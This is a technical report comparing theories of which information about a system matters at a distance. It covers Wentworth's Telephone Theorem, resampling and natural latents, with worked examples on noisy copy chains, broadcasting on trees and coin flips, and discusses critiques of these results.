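# What makes information about a system relevant far from it: renormalization, causal abstraction and redundancy compared

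## The question and the concepts it needs

Any workable description of a physical system, a computer program or an economy leaves out most of the detail. One explanation for why these descriptions still work is that only a few details make a difference far from where they occur. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have built a theory of concepts on this idea. In their theory, a good concept summarizes the details that matter at a distance.

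John Wentworth (2020), in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, introduced the idea with everyday cases. When someone types "4+3" into a Python shell, the processor represents the sum as voltages in small patches of metal and silicon. The exact voltages in the arithmetic unit affect anything more than a few microns away, including the monitor, only through the numbers they encode. Similarly, an astronomer predicting the path of the Sun treats every other star as a point, because at such distances only a star's total mass and the position of its centre of mass affect the answer.

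The rest of the star's structure does affect the answer, but very little. A lopsided star pulls slightly differently from a round one, and the relative correction scales with the square of the ratio of the star's size to its distance. For a star the size of the Sun, at the distance of the nearest neighbouring system, the correction is less than one part in 10¹⁵.

Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, make a larger claim, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that minds built very differently converge on roughly the same ones. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that if the hypothesis holds, someone with the right mathematics should be able to look inside a neural network and find the concepts that people use.

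### A condition on summaries

Write X for some variable, such as the state of the arithmetic unit, and f(X) for a summary of it: a function that keeps some of the information in X and discards the rest. Around X lies a nearby set of variables that count as close to it. Everything outside that set counts as far away; call it X_far. Wentworth's predictive condition on a summary is

P[X_far | f(X)] = P[X_far | X].

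Someone who knows only the summary must make exactly the same forecasts about the far variables as someone who knows X in full. (The post pairs this with a causal version, about the effects of setting X to a value.)

Keeping all of X satisfies the condition, so we want the smallest summary that also satisfies it. This summary groups two values of X together exactly when they lead to the same forecast. All the voltages that the circuit treats as a 1 form one class, and all the arrangements of matter with the same mass and the same centre form another kind of class, to a good approximation.

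The relevance of one variable can depend on the value of another. In Wentworth's example, a program returns one of two variables depending on a test, so a summary could keep whatever might matter in some case or only what matters on average. He chooses to average over everything inside the nearby set. An engineer who asks how one voltage affects the output is content to average over the likely voltages of the neighbouring wires.

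Much therefore depends on the choice of nearby set, which the post leaves to the application. The variables might have positions in space or time, or in a graph. The post's own examples measure distance in different ways. It is measured in microns for the chip, on an interstellar scale for the stars, and in steps for a sampling algorithm whose outputs become roughly independent when enough steps separate them. In a fourth example, a driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can ignore most of the route through the Bay Area when choosing a route through Los Angeles, apart from the highway taken in between and the rough time of arrival.

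A small example shows how much the choice of nearby set can matter. Let M be a one-bit message and K a fair coin toss, independent of M. A transmitter sends M if K is 0 and the opposite of M if K is 1. If K is in the nearby set of M, the only far variable is the transmitted bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever M is, so the smallest summary of M is empty. If K is instead outside the nearby set, with the physical set-up unchanged, K and the transmitted bit together determine M, so the summary has to keep all of M.

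A similar problem is that the relevant information may depend on direction. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, described a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out a television show and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that boundaries drawn outward along different directions may yield different abstractions. His slides report that the summaries are low-dimensional in practice, which would help to explain why science is possible. But the slides' wording is that "we can pick the chunks so that" this happens, so the low dimensionality may be partly due to how the chunks are picked.

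The condition also depends on which probabilities are used. A reader of Wentworth's 2020 post raised row hammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The exact charges in a memory chip are irrelevant to anything at a distance under ordinary programs, but they become relevant under row hammer, so a summary that is adequate for ordinary programs fails during the attack.

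### Information, graphs and interventions

Comparing ways of choosing the nearby set takes a few concepts from information theory and from the study of causation.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the variable's possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.469 bits, because guessing tails is usually right.

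Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If a friend reports a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in ten, whether it landed heads or tails, the report provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the toss.

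Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a die of unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones because they are evidence of the bias, but they don't improve the predictions of someone who already knows the bias.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, in which the knob influences the gas level, the gas level and the igniter influence the flame, and the flame influences how well the meat cooks. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph omits the gas level, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame. The number of arrows between two variables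 is therefore not a fixed measure of how far apart they are, because adding or dropping variables in between can change it.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on its two sides independent. On the grill, the flame alone is one: a cook who can see the flame gains nothing from the position of the knob when predicting whether the meat will burn. (Textbooks often use the term more narrowly, for the set that shields one particular variable from all the others.)

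An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system, as opposed to observing it. Mathematically, it replaces the equation for that variable with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, a cook who sees a low flame can infer something about the gas, but one who produces the low flame by other means, such as kerosene and a match, learns nothing about the gas. The meat comes out equally rare in both cases.

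The most important theorem about these quantities here is the data-processing inequality. If U influences X, X influences Y, and Y has no other connection to U, then Y cannot carry more information about U than X does: I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X). Anyone who holds X could produce a variable just like Y by applying the same processing and tossing coins for the noise. Any extra information about U would therefore have to come from the coins, which have nothing to do with U. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, call the inequality the method of choice for proving that things are impossible in information theory.

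The bookkeeping agrees. Since Y adds nothing about U for someone who knows X, the pair (X, Y) carries exactly I(U;X) bits about U. Counted in the other order, the same total is I(U;Y) plus whatever X still adds for someone who knows Y, written I(U;X|Y). Hence

I(U;Y) = I(U;X) − I(U;X|Y),

and the last term is never negative. Processing preserves the information in full only when that term is zero.

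Wentworth's condition is this case of equality. A summary f(X) is computed from X, so it can carry at most as much information about the far variables as X does, and it satisfies the predictive condition exactly when it carries all of that information. The number of bits about the far variables that a summary loses is therefore a natural measure of how badly it fails.

### A chain of noisy copies

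This report compares the theories using a single example, a chain of bits. The first bit, X₀, is fair. X₁ is a copy of X₀, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and so on. Each copying step flips the bit with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps.

We can calculate how much information about the start survives by writing the bit's two values as +1 and −1. Each step then multiplies the value by +1 with probability 0.9 and by −1 with probability 0.1, so the average multiplier is 0.8. Because the steps are independent, their averages multiply, and the correlation between the start and link n is 0.8ⁿ. The chance that link n matches the start is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, and we can calculate the mutual information from that chance as we did for the friend's report of the coin toss.

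| Copying steps | Correlation with the start | Chance of matching the start | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.820 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.554 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.506 | 0.0001 |

The data-processing inequality guarantees only that the last column never rises. The strong version that Polyanskiy and Wu survey also limits how much information can survive each step. If a step flips a bit with probability δ, the information about any earlier variable shrinks to at most (1 − 2δ)² of what it was, which is 0.64 at δ = 0.1. Ten steps therefore leave at most 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012 bits, and the true figure is 0.008. Far down the chain, each step leaves about 64% of the information, so the amount remaining halves about every step and a half but never reaches zero.

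Now let each link carry a second bit, fair at the start and independent of the first, which every step copies without error. The starting pair holds 2 bits. The next link carries 1.53 bits about it, and the tenth carries 1.008. Information is guaranteed to shrink by some factor below 1 at each step only if the step cannot pass on any message with complete certainty. These steps pass on the second bit with certainty, so no such factor applies to the pair as a whole.

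The predictive condition does not quite match the intuition that the exact bit matters far away and the noisy bit is a local detail. Suppose X is the starting pair and its nearby set is the next nine links, so that the far variables begin at link ten. (Link ten is a Markov blanket between the start and everything after it, so the later links add no further information.) A summary that keeps only the exact bit loses just 0.008 bits, but the condition is an equation, so even this small loss violates it. If the noisy bit started as 1, then link ten has a 1 in that place with probability 0.554, whereas someone who knows only the exact bit would say 0.5. The smallest summary that satisfies the condition keeps both bits, even if the far variables begin at link one thousand.

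So the condition needs either a limit, in which the distance grows without bound, or a tolerance for small losses. With a tolerance, the choice of nearby set matters again. Anyone who accepts a loss of 0.01 bits may drop the noisy bit when the far variables begin at link ten, but not when they begin at link nine, where the loss is 0.013 bits. With an empty nearby set, the loss is 0.531 bits, more than half of what the noisy bit held. Whether that bit counts as a local detail therefore depends on the tolerance and on where the far variables begin, and the chain determines neither.

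### Four meanings of "far"

Four bodies of work each offer a way to determine which information about a system is relevant far from it. The first treats distance as a series of layers that every influence must cross, and Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what gets through as the number of layers grows without limit. The second looks for information recoverable from each of several parts of a system alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden variable with this property a natural latent if it also accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Renormalization, a technique from physics, measures distance by length scale. It repeatedly replaces many detailed variables with fewer, coarser ones and tracks which quantities grow in influence and which fade. Causal abstraction uses interventions instead of distance. Under it, a simple model of a detailed system is acceptable when matching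 interventions on the two have matching effects.

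## Distance as layers that a message must cross

In the game of Telephone, players stand in a line and each whispers a message to the next. By the end of the line the words are usually unrecognisable, though the last player may still have a fair idea of how long the message was. Wentworth models the whole physical world this way in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). Physical influences are local, so anything that travels from one place to another has to pass through the layers between them. The number of layers serves as the distance.

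Each layer is a Markov blanket, made up of the values that cross a line drawn through the system's causal graph with the source on one side. A second line further out, enclosing the first, gives the next layer. M₀ denotes the source, and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on denote the successive layers. In Wentworth's example of a thermometer some way from a toaster, the layers are made of the air molecules in between. The air is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, which an observer can correct for, so only unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information.

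A layer has to include every route from the source. A reader of the post objected that people often recover messages they have missed, for instance by asking the speaker again a week later, but in that case the speaker's memory of the message is part of every layer in between. Once a complete layer lacks some information about the source, no later layer can contain it. Another reader pointed out that starlight seems to reach the eye in a single step. Wentworth answered that the light crosses a great many layers of nearly empty space, and that this seems like one step because each layer passes the information on almost perfectly.

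### Why the losses must die out

The proof starts from the data-processing inequality, which guarantees that I(M₀;Mₙ), the information that layer n has about the source, never rises as n grows. Since mutual information also cannot be negative, I(M₀;Mₙ) must approach a limit if it starts out finite. The limit may be zero, as it is for the noisy bit in the chain of copies.

The loss between layer n and a later layer n + k follows from the identity behind that inequality:

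I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ).

Since the information approaches a limit, the earlier layer adds as little as we like to the later one, for every k, once n is large enough.

Now consider the posterior, meaning the probabilities that an observer assigns to the possible values of the source after seeing a layer. An observer who sees layers n and n + 1 together has the same posterior as one who sees layer n alone, because everything in layer n + 1 that depends on the source came through layer n. If no information disappears between the two layers, the observer who sees both also has the same posterior as one who sees only layer n + 1. Hence

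P[M₀ | Mₙ] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁]

for every pair of values that can occur together.

If a step loses a little information, the two posteriors differ a little. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the step loses ε bits, the probabilities the two posteriors assign to any given event differ by at most √(0.35ε) on average. For a loss of 0.01 bits, this bound is 0.06.

The posterior is a summary of the layer that keeps everything the layer contains about the source, because an observer who learned only the posterior would adopt it unchanged. So two successive layers that are equally informative about the source share a quantity, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), that accounts for all of that information. Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. In Telephone, the length of the message would satisfy such a constraint if every player preserved it exactly. Leon Lang (2023), in *Making the Telephone Theorem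 and Its Proof Precise*, also proved the converse for variables with finitely many values. If two successive layers share a quantity that carries all their information about the source, they are equally informative about it.

Over an infinite chain, the agreement only has to hold in the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long critique of Wentworth's research, proved that the posteriors converge: far enough out, the chance of any noticeable difference from their limit is as small as we like. (For a source with finitely many values, they also converge along almost every individual run of the chain. The posterior from layer n is the same as the posterior from layer n and all later layers together, and a textbook result, Lévy's downward theorem, covers collections that shrink in this way.)

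In the chain that carries an exact bit and a noisy one, an observer who reads the noisy bit as 1 at link 10 assigns probability 0.554 to its having started as 1. At link 11 the probability is 0.543. It falls at every link and approaches 0.5, so in the limit the posterior gives information only about the exact bit. Taking the limit therefore discards the noisy bit, which the predictive condition keeps at every finite distance.

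### A box of gas

Layers can follow one another in time as well as in space. For a sealed box of gas, Wentworth takes the layers to be the complete states of all the molecules at successive moments. The molecules collide chaotically, so tiny quantum uncertainties grow until an early state implies almost nothing about a later one. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay exactly the same, so they carry information across any length of time. Physicists calculate the temperature, density and pressure of a gas at equilibrium from these same three quantities.

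The example depends on the quantum uncertainty. If the molecules followed Newton's laws exactly, each state would determine every earlier one and no information would disappear, so the surviving summary would be the exact position and velocity of every molecule. The theorem holds in both cases, but the short list of three quantities comes from physics. Wentworth acknowledges that anyone who found another constraint on the molecules' motion might want to add it.

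### Strings copied from strings

Information can survive even when no single carrier of it is reliable. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each copy has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ². The person then cuts two copies of each copy, throws the old ones away and repeats this indefinitely, so layer n has 2ⁿ strings.

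A single string in layer n has accumulated n errors, so its error variance is nσ², which grows without limit. The average length of the layer does much better. In layer 1, it contains the average of two independent errors, which has variance σ²/2. Layer 2 adds the average of four new errors, with variance σ²/4, and layer k adds σ²/2ᵏ. The average of layer n therefore has error variance

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

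which never exceeds σ².

| Layer | Number of strings | Error variance of one string | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | σ² | 0.500σ² |
| 2 | 4 | 2σ² | 0.750σ² |
| 5 | 32 | 5σ² | 0.969σ² |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10σ² | 0.999σ² |

The strings in any layer are, together, at least as informative as one measurement of the original with error variance σ². Suppose the original's length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3σ. The strings in layer 1 then carry 2.12 bits of information about it, and the total falls toward 1.66 bits in later layers. A single string from layer 100 carries only 0.06 bits.

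No two successive layers agree exactly. For example, the averages of layers 10 and 11 differ by the average of 2,048 fresh errors, typically about 0.02σ, and have zero probability of being equal. But the differences shrink fast enough for the averages to converge, which is all Wentworth's theorem requires. He calls this "the big loophole".

The result also depends on which layers we choose. A single line of descent, from the original to a copy and then to a copy of that copy, is also a chain in which each string separates the earlier ones from the later ones. The theorem applies to this chain too, but no information survives in the limit. Wentworth's later definition of the surviving information involves resampling the parts of a system and needs no layers.

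Lang objected, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that the theorem concerns what distant layers reveal about a fixed source, whereas a concept is supposed to be a summary of something nearby that predicts distant things. The two can differ. In the strings example, the distant strings share only a noisy estimate of the original length, but predicting that estimate as well as possible requires knowing the original length exactly.

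### Bits copied down a tree

The length of the string survives whatever the value of σ. For a bit, survival depends on the amount of noise. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, studied a fair bit that starts at the root of a tree and travels down its branches. Each branch flips the bit with probability p, independently of the others, and an observer who sees only the bits at level n tries to work out the root. If every bit has b copies at the next level, the observer can go on doing better than a coin toss at any depth exactly when

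b(1 − 2p)² > 1.

With two copies and p = 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.28, so information about the root survives. With p = 0.2, it is 0.72, and the information decays to zero. The threshold is p ≈ 0.146. The historical summary in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) traces the left-hand side to 1966 work by Kesten and Stigum. Mathematicians first proved the condition for regular trees, where every bit has the same number of copies. Evans and colleagues were among those who extended it to irregular trees.

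The string calculation shows where the condition comes from. With the values of a bit written as +1 and −1, each level multiplies the signal by 1 − 2p on average, as in the chain. An observer who estimates the root from the average of level n has to scale that average up to compensate, and this also magnifies the errors. The copying errors at level k add

(1 − (1 − 2p)²) / [b(1 − 2p)²]ᵏ

to the variance of the estimate. If b(1 − 2p)² is above 1, these additions shrink geometrically and their total stays finite, as it does for the strings. For b = 2 and p = 0.1, the total is 1.29. If b(1 − 2p)² is below 1, each level adds more error than the last, and the estimate becomes useless. The lengths of the strings do not shrink towards zero on average, so no amount of noise prevents them from surviving.

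When the average fails to estimate the root, more elaborate methods fail too. *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy, 2020) proves this by replacing each noisy copy with one that is perfect with probability (1 − 2p)² and blank otherwise, which never makes the root harder to estimate. Information about the root then reaches level n only along an unbroken path of perfect copies. The expected number of such paths is [b(1 − 2p)²]ⁿ, and level n carries at most that many bits of information about the root. With b = 2 and p = 0.2, the 1,024 bits at level 10 together carry at most 0.037 bits of information about the root.

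Gu and colleagues correct a lower bound from Evans and colleagues. For p = 0.1, the corrected bound implies that at least 0.31 bits survive at every depth, while the single chain with the same noise has 0.008 bits left after ten steps. The amount that survives therefore depends on how noisy each step is and how many copies each layer contains, as well as on the number of layers.

The surviving amount can also be very small. Just below the critical noise, it is roughly proportional to how far p is below that level. The bounds in Gu and colleagues imply that roughly 0.08 to 0.14 bits survive with two copies and p one percentage point below the critical level. Wentworth's slogan that "information not perfectly conserved is completely lost" therefore needs careful reading, because a small fraction of a bit can survive indefinitely after the first few levels have destroyed the rest.

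Whether a message survives also depends on how its copies connect. In *Information and inference on trees*, Polyanskiy (2020) considers a bit that spreads across a grid, where each site can combine the noisy bits it receives from several neighbours. He conjectures that in two dimensions the bit always disappears, however low the noise, but that in three or more it can survive if the noise is low enough.

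Wentworth suspects that whenever layers agree only in the limit, they agree on some average over independent errors. This fits trees that carry bits, where a majority vote over a level is enough to detect the root whenever any information about it survives. The guess is harder to defend for trees that carry more than two symbols, which Mossel and Peres studied in *Information flow on trees* (2003).

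Suppose each symbol in a tree is copied twice, and each copy keeps its parent's symbol with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes a symbol at random. With two possible symbols, this is the same as p = 0.2, so the root is undetectable in the limit. With enough possible symbols, the root remains detectable, by an earlier result that Mossel and Peres cite, because the number of copies times the probability of keeping the symbol is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. But Mossel and Peres proved that even then, the number of times each symbol appears at level n gives no information about the root in the limit.

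The information must therefore be in the positions of the symbols. If two sister branches both point to the same symbol out of thousands, that is probably not a coincidence. So what survives is not always a plain average over the layer, although it might be an average of something more complicated.

### How much the theorem establishes

Wentworth's larger claim was that, in most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. He once wrote that the theorem made this "basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension. Chan and colleagues disagreed, because the claim is about that dimension. The theorem also applies to a chain that passes on everything perfectly, where the summary is as large as the source.

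Wentworth conceded in his reply that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. He explained that his intuitions from physics had led him to assume deterministic constraints are low-dimensional in practice, which he called "arguably not true in general at all".

Chan and colleagues also point out that the constraints may fail to be deterministic at every finite layer. They quote a later summary where Wentworth describes them as quantities "exactly equal between two parts of the system". That description is true of the gas's energy but false of the strings' average length, as his own post makes clear.

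Nate Soares also objected that the theorem covers only the infinite case, in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). Wentworth agreed that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite distances, where most useful concepts apply.

The proof does yield a weak result for finite chains, because the losses along a chain cannot add up to more than the entropy of the source. If the source is one fair bit, fewer than 100 steps can lose more than 0.01 bits each, however long the chain is. But this bound doesn't identify which steps those are, and a small loss may be a large share of what remains. At link 20 of the noisy chain, only 0.0001 bits of information about the bit at link 0 remain, so successive posteriors are nearly equal even though the next step destroys more than a third of that information.

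Lang's comment on the post also said that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological". In what he called an uncharitable summary, he reduced the theorem to two statements. The first is that to predict the source from a layer, it is enough to keep the posterior for the source, which he considered a tautology. The second is that the posteriors stop changing in the long run, which he regarded as the observation that a chain cannot keep losing information forever. He added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that he had not found the proof trivial.

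The charge is fair if the surviving quantity is just the posterior, because a good summary should save us from calculating a posterior over a large system. Wentworth defends the theorem by arguing that researchers can instead look for quantities on which neighbouring layers agree, such as energy. That means solving equations, which is often hard but much easier than summing over every possible state of the system. Lang replied, in effect, that he had no idea how to find such quantities in general. Physicists had found them for the gas long before the theorem.

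## Redundancy: information that many parts carry

In the Telephone Theorem, the information that survives depends on how we draw the layers, as in the example of the copied strings. Someone who doesn't yet know what matters in a system may not know how to draw them either, so Wentworth looked for a definition that doesn't need layers.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* starts from the observation that people can learn the same thing in many places. Someone can learn from almost any pencil that pencils have graphite cores, then use that knowledge with almost any other pencil. Information carried by many parts of a system should survive the loss of any one of them.

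### Discarding a part and redrawing it

Resampling is a procedure for isolating the information that many parts of a system carry. It starts with the values of all the system's variables. Each step replaces one variable's value with a new one, drawn from that variable's probability distribution given the current values of all the others. After many steps on different variables, whatever information about the starting values remains is the redundant information.

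Statisticians use essentially this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting values, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about those values that remains however long the procedure runs.

His main example is a gear turning in a gearbox. If we divide its surface into patches of about a hundred atoms, the average motion in any patch gives a reasonably precise estimate of the gear's rotation speed. If we discard one patch and redraw its atoms, the other patches still determine the speed, so the redrawn atoms turn with the gear, but their individual jiggling starts afresh and soon bears no relation to what it was.

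With only two variables, resampling reproduces the chain of noisy copies. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and records the result incorrectly one time in ten. If either the result or the record is redrawn given the other, the two differ with probability 0.1, so each redraw is one more noisy copy. After ten redraws, only 0.008 bits of information about the original record remain. If the records are always right, every redraw gives the same value and the bit survives indefinitely. Resampling the chain that carries an exact bit and a noisy one keeps the exact bit and loses the noisy one, even though the procedure doesn't use distance.

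But someone has to choose how many times to redraw. Wentworth considers a stick and n independent measurements of its length, each with a standard error of σ. Each round redraws the length from the measurements and then the measurements from the length, and each of these two steps shifts the average by about σ/√n. After T rounds, the average has typically moved by σ√(2T/n). With 10,000 measurements and σ = 1 cm, it moves about 0.14 cm in a hundred rounds and 14 cm in a million.

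In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, enough redraws destroy all information about the original values. Wentworth therefore assumes an infinite system, and what information survives then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws goes to infinity first. He wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties and hope for a mathematician to resolve them, but a year later Chan and colleagues noted that none had.

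They also pointed out that redrawing one variable at a time preserves even information that only two variables share. A good concept should have many more than two copies, so in practice we would redraw several variables at once. Resampling removes the need to choose layers, but we must instead choose how many variables to redraw together and how often.

### One summary for every set of layers

Wentworth argued that variables far apart are independent given the values of all the quantities that resampling conserves. He claimed this holds however we draw the layers between the variables, as long as the layers are nested Markov blankets that do not overlap. A single summary would then replace all the different summaries that the Telephone Theorem produces.

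The argument begins with a factorization theorem. In a local system, each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. According to the theorem, the system stays local given the conserved quantities. For instance, given a gear's rotation, the remaining vibrations still pass only between adjacent patches.

This needs a proof, because learning something about a whole system can link parts that were independent. For example, two dice rolls are independent, but someone who knows that they add up to 7 can work out either one from the other.

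The rest of the argument applies the Telephone Theorem to what remains. Over enough layers, only quantities on which successive layers agree can survive. Resampling conserves any such quantity, because when one layer is redrawn, the other layers still determine the quantity's value. It is therefore already among the conserved quantities, and once those are known, no further information about the source gets through.

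The factorization theorem has no valid proof. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that his proof sketch was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. There is still an argument for a weaker claim, that the conserved quantities contain every Telephone summary. Each redraw changes at most one layer, and the other layers still determine the summary, so it stays the same. Chan and colleagues only sketched this argument, and warned that they had not formalized it and could not be sure a proof exists.

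Proving the weaker argument would still not establish the original claim, because a summary that contains everything distant parts share may also contain other information. Knowing that extra information can make independent parts dependent, as in the dice example.

Wentworth later found a version that works exactly for finite systems. It starts from a state drawn from the system's probability distribution and runs T steps of resampling. Each step redraws only variables that are not neighbours of one another, so influence travels at most one link per step. The final values at two places more than 2T links apart therefore depend on separate random draws and separate parts of the starting state, which makes them exactly independent given that state. The final state has the same distribution as the original system, so the starting state can serve as a hidden variable behind the system.

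This repairs the independence claim but doesn't provide a small summary, because the starting state is as detailed as the system itself. Someone also has to choose the distance T.

### Natural latents

Natural latents do without layers, graphs and redraws. They need only a division of the system into parts. A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain the parts, and Wentworth and Lorell call it natural if it meets two conditions. For two parts X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ must satisfy

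mediation: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0,

redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing about one part from the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In real systems both hold only approximately, with errors measured in bits.

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any patch reveals the colour, but it doesn't mediate between the patches, because they share much other information. The complete state of one part always mediates between that part and another, but the other part rarely determines it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions when the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Each chunk has the same temperature, and once that is known, the molecules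 in one chunk give no further information about those in another.

The main theorem, Mediator Determines Redund, is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Each of them determines Λ′, so they share the information in Λ′, and Λ must carry it.

With errors, the theorem for two parts becomes

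H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ but is still uncertain about Λ′. Learning X₁ would leave at most H(Λ′|X₁) bits of this uncertainty, and the amount it removes is the information X₁ provides about Λ′. Since knowing X₂ would leave at most H(Λ′|X₂) bits of uncertainty about Λ′, X₁ can provide at most H(Λ′|X₂) bits more information about Λ′ than about X₂. The information X₁ provides about X₂, once Λ is known, is the mediation error.

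A natural latent meets both conditions, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two exact natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

### Translation between two models

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's concepts must be expressible in another's. Two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internal variables, a difficulty they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

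Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The translation theorem assumes that they agree on how to pick out two parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, and that they assign the same joint probabilities to those parts, though they may disagree about everything else. It also assumes that each uses a latent that mediates between the two parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows directly from Mediator Determines Redund. For the "only if", Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₂ doesn't help to predict X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

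The theorem guarantees a translation only from Bob's latent to Alice's. Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's, and if it isn't natural itself, she may be unable to reconstruct it. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, and finding or computing one can be hard. Chan and colleagues had already raised this problem for Wentworth's earlier results. A one-way permutation scrambles a message without losing any information, so information-theoretic measures don't distinguish the scrambled version from the original. Yet recovering the message takes an infeasible amount of computation.

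Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The choice of parts is also a difficulty, because dividing the same system differently can give different natural latents or none. Whether the theorem helps people state goals to an AI system depends on both problems.

### Two batches of coin flips

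Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the two batches could easily have different medians.

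If each batch is allowed an error of 0.058 bits, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Since the first batch has no error, the sharper inequality above lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits, which is below both bounds.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" by low conditional entropy and leaves open whether this means a definite guess is usually right. It does, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to half the conditional entropy in bits. For Carol, the limit is 2.9%, and the two medians disagree about 1.8% of the time.

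The example illustrates the theorem well, but neither of its two variables is a good natural latent. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for slightly less than one bit, so its mediation error is about 2.9 bits. The bias accounts for all 3.9 bits, but 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin determine it only to within about 0.016. Carol could round the bias to a coarse scale. A finer scale would explain more of the dependence between the batches, but their estimates of the bias would round to different values more often.

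### The two ends of the chain

In the chain that carries an exact bit and a noisy one, the exact bit is a poor natural latent for neighbouring links and a good one for distant links. Let the two parts be the first link and link n. Either link determines the exact bit, so its redundancy error is zero. Its mediation error is the information that the two noisy bits still share, which is 0.531 bits after one copying step and 0.008 bits after ten. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, a random process in which some component of the state stays fixed for T steps while the rest is scrambled.

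Another candidate latent is the first link with both of its bits. It satisfies mediation exactly, but its redundancy error is the uncertainty that link n leaves about the noisy bit's starting value. After one step this error is 0.469 bits, slightly less than the 0.531 bits for the exact bit alone. After two steps the exact bit has the smaller error, 0.320 bits against 0.680, and after ten steps the errors are 0.008 and 0.992. Distance therefore affects both the size of the errors and which latent is best, even though it isn't part of the definition.

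These figures also show that the inequality can hold with equality. The complete first link contains one bit that the exact bit does not, and the bound on this difference after one step is 0.531 + 0.469 = 1. The sum is also 1 at every other distance. No better general bound is therefore possible, and the uniqueness of natural latents means little unless the errors are small compared with the amount of information involved.

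### Older measures of shared information

Information theorists had studied both conditions separately long before. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest exactly redundant variable, meaning the largest variable that each of the two determines. In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined it instead as the least information about the pair that a mediator must carry, where a mediator is a hidden variable that makes the two independent once its value is known. Gács and Körner's quantity is at most the mutual information of the two variables, which is at most Wyner's quantity.

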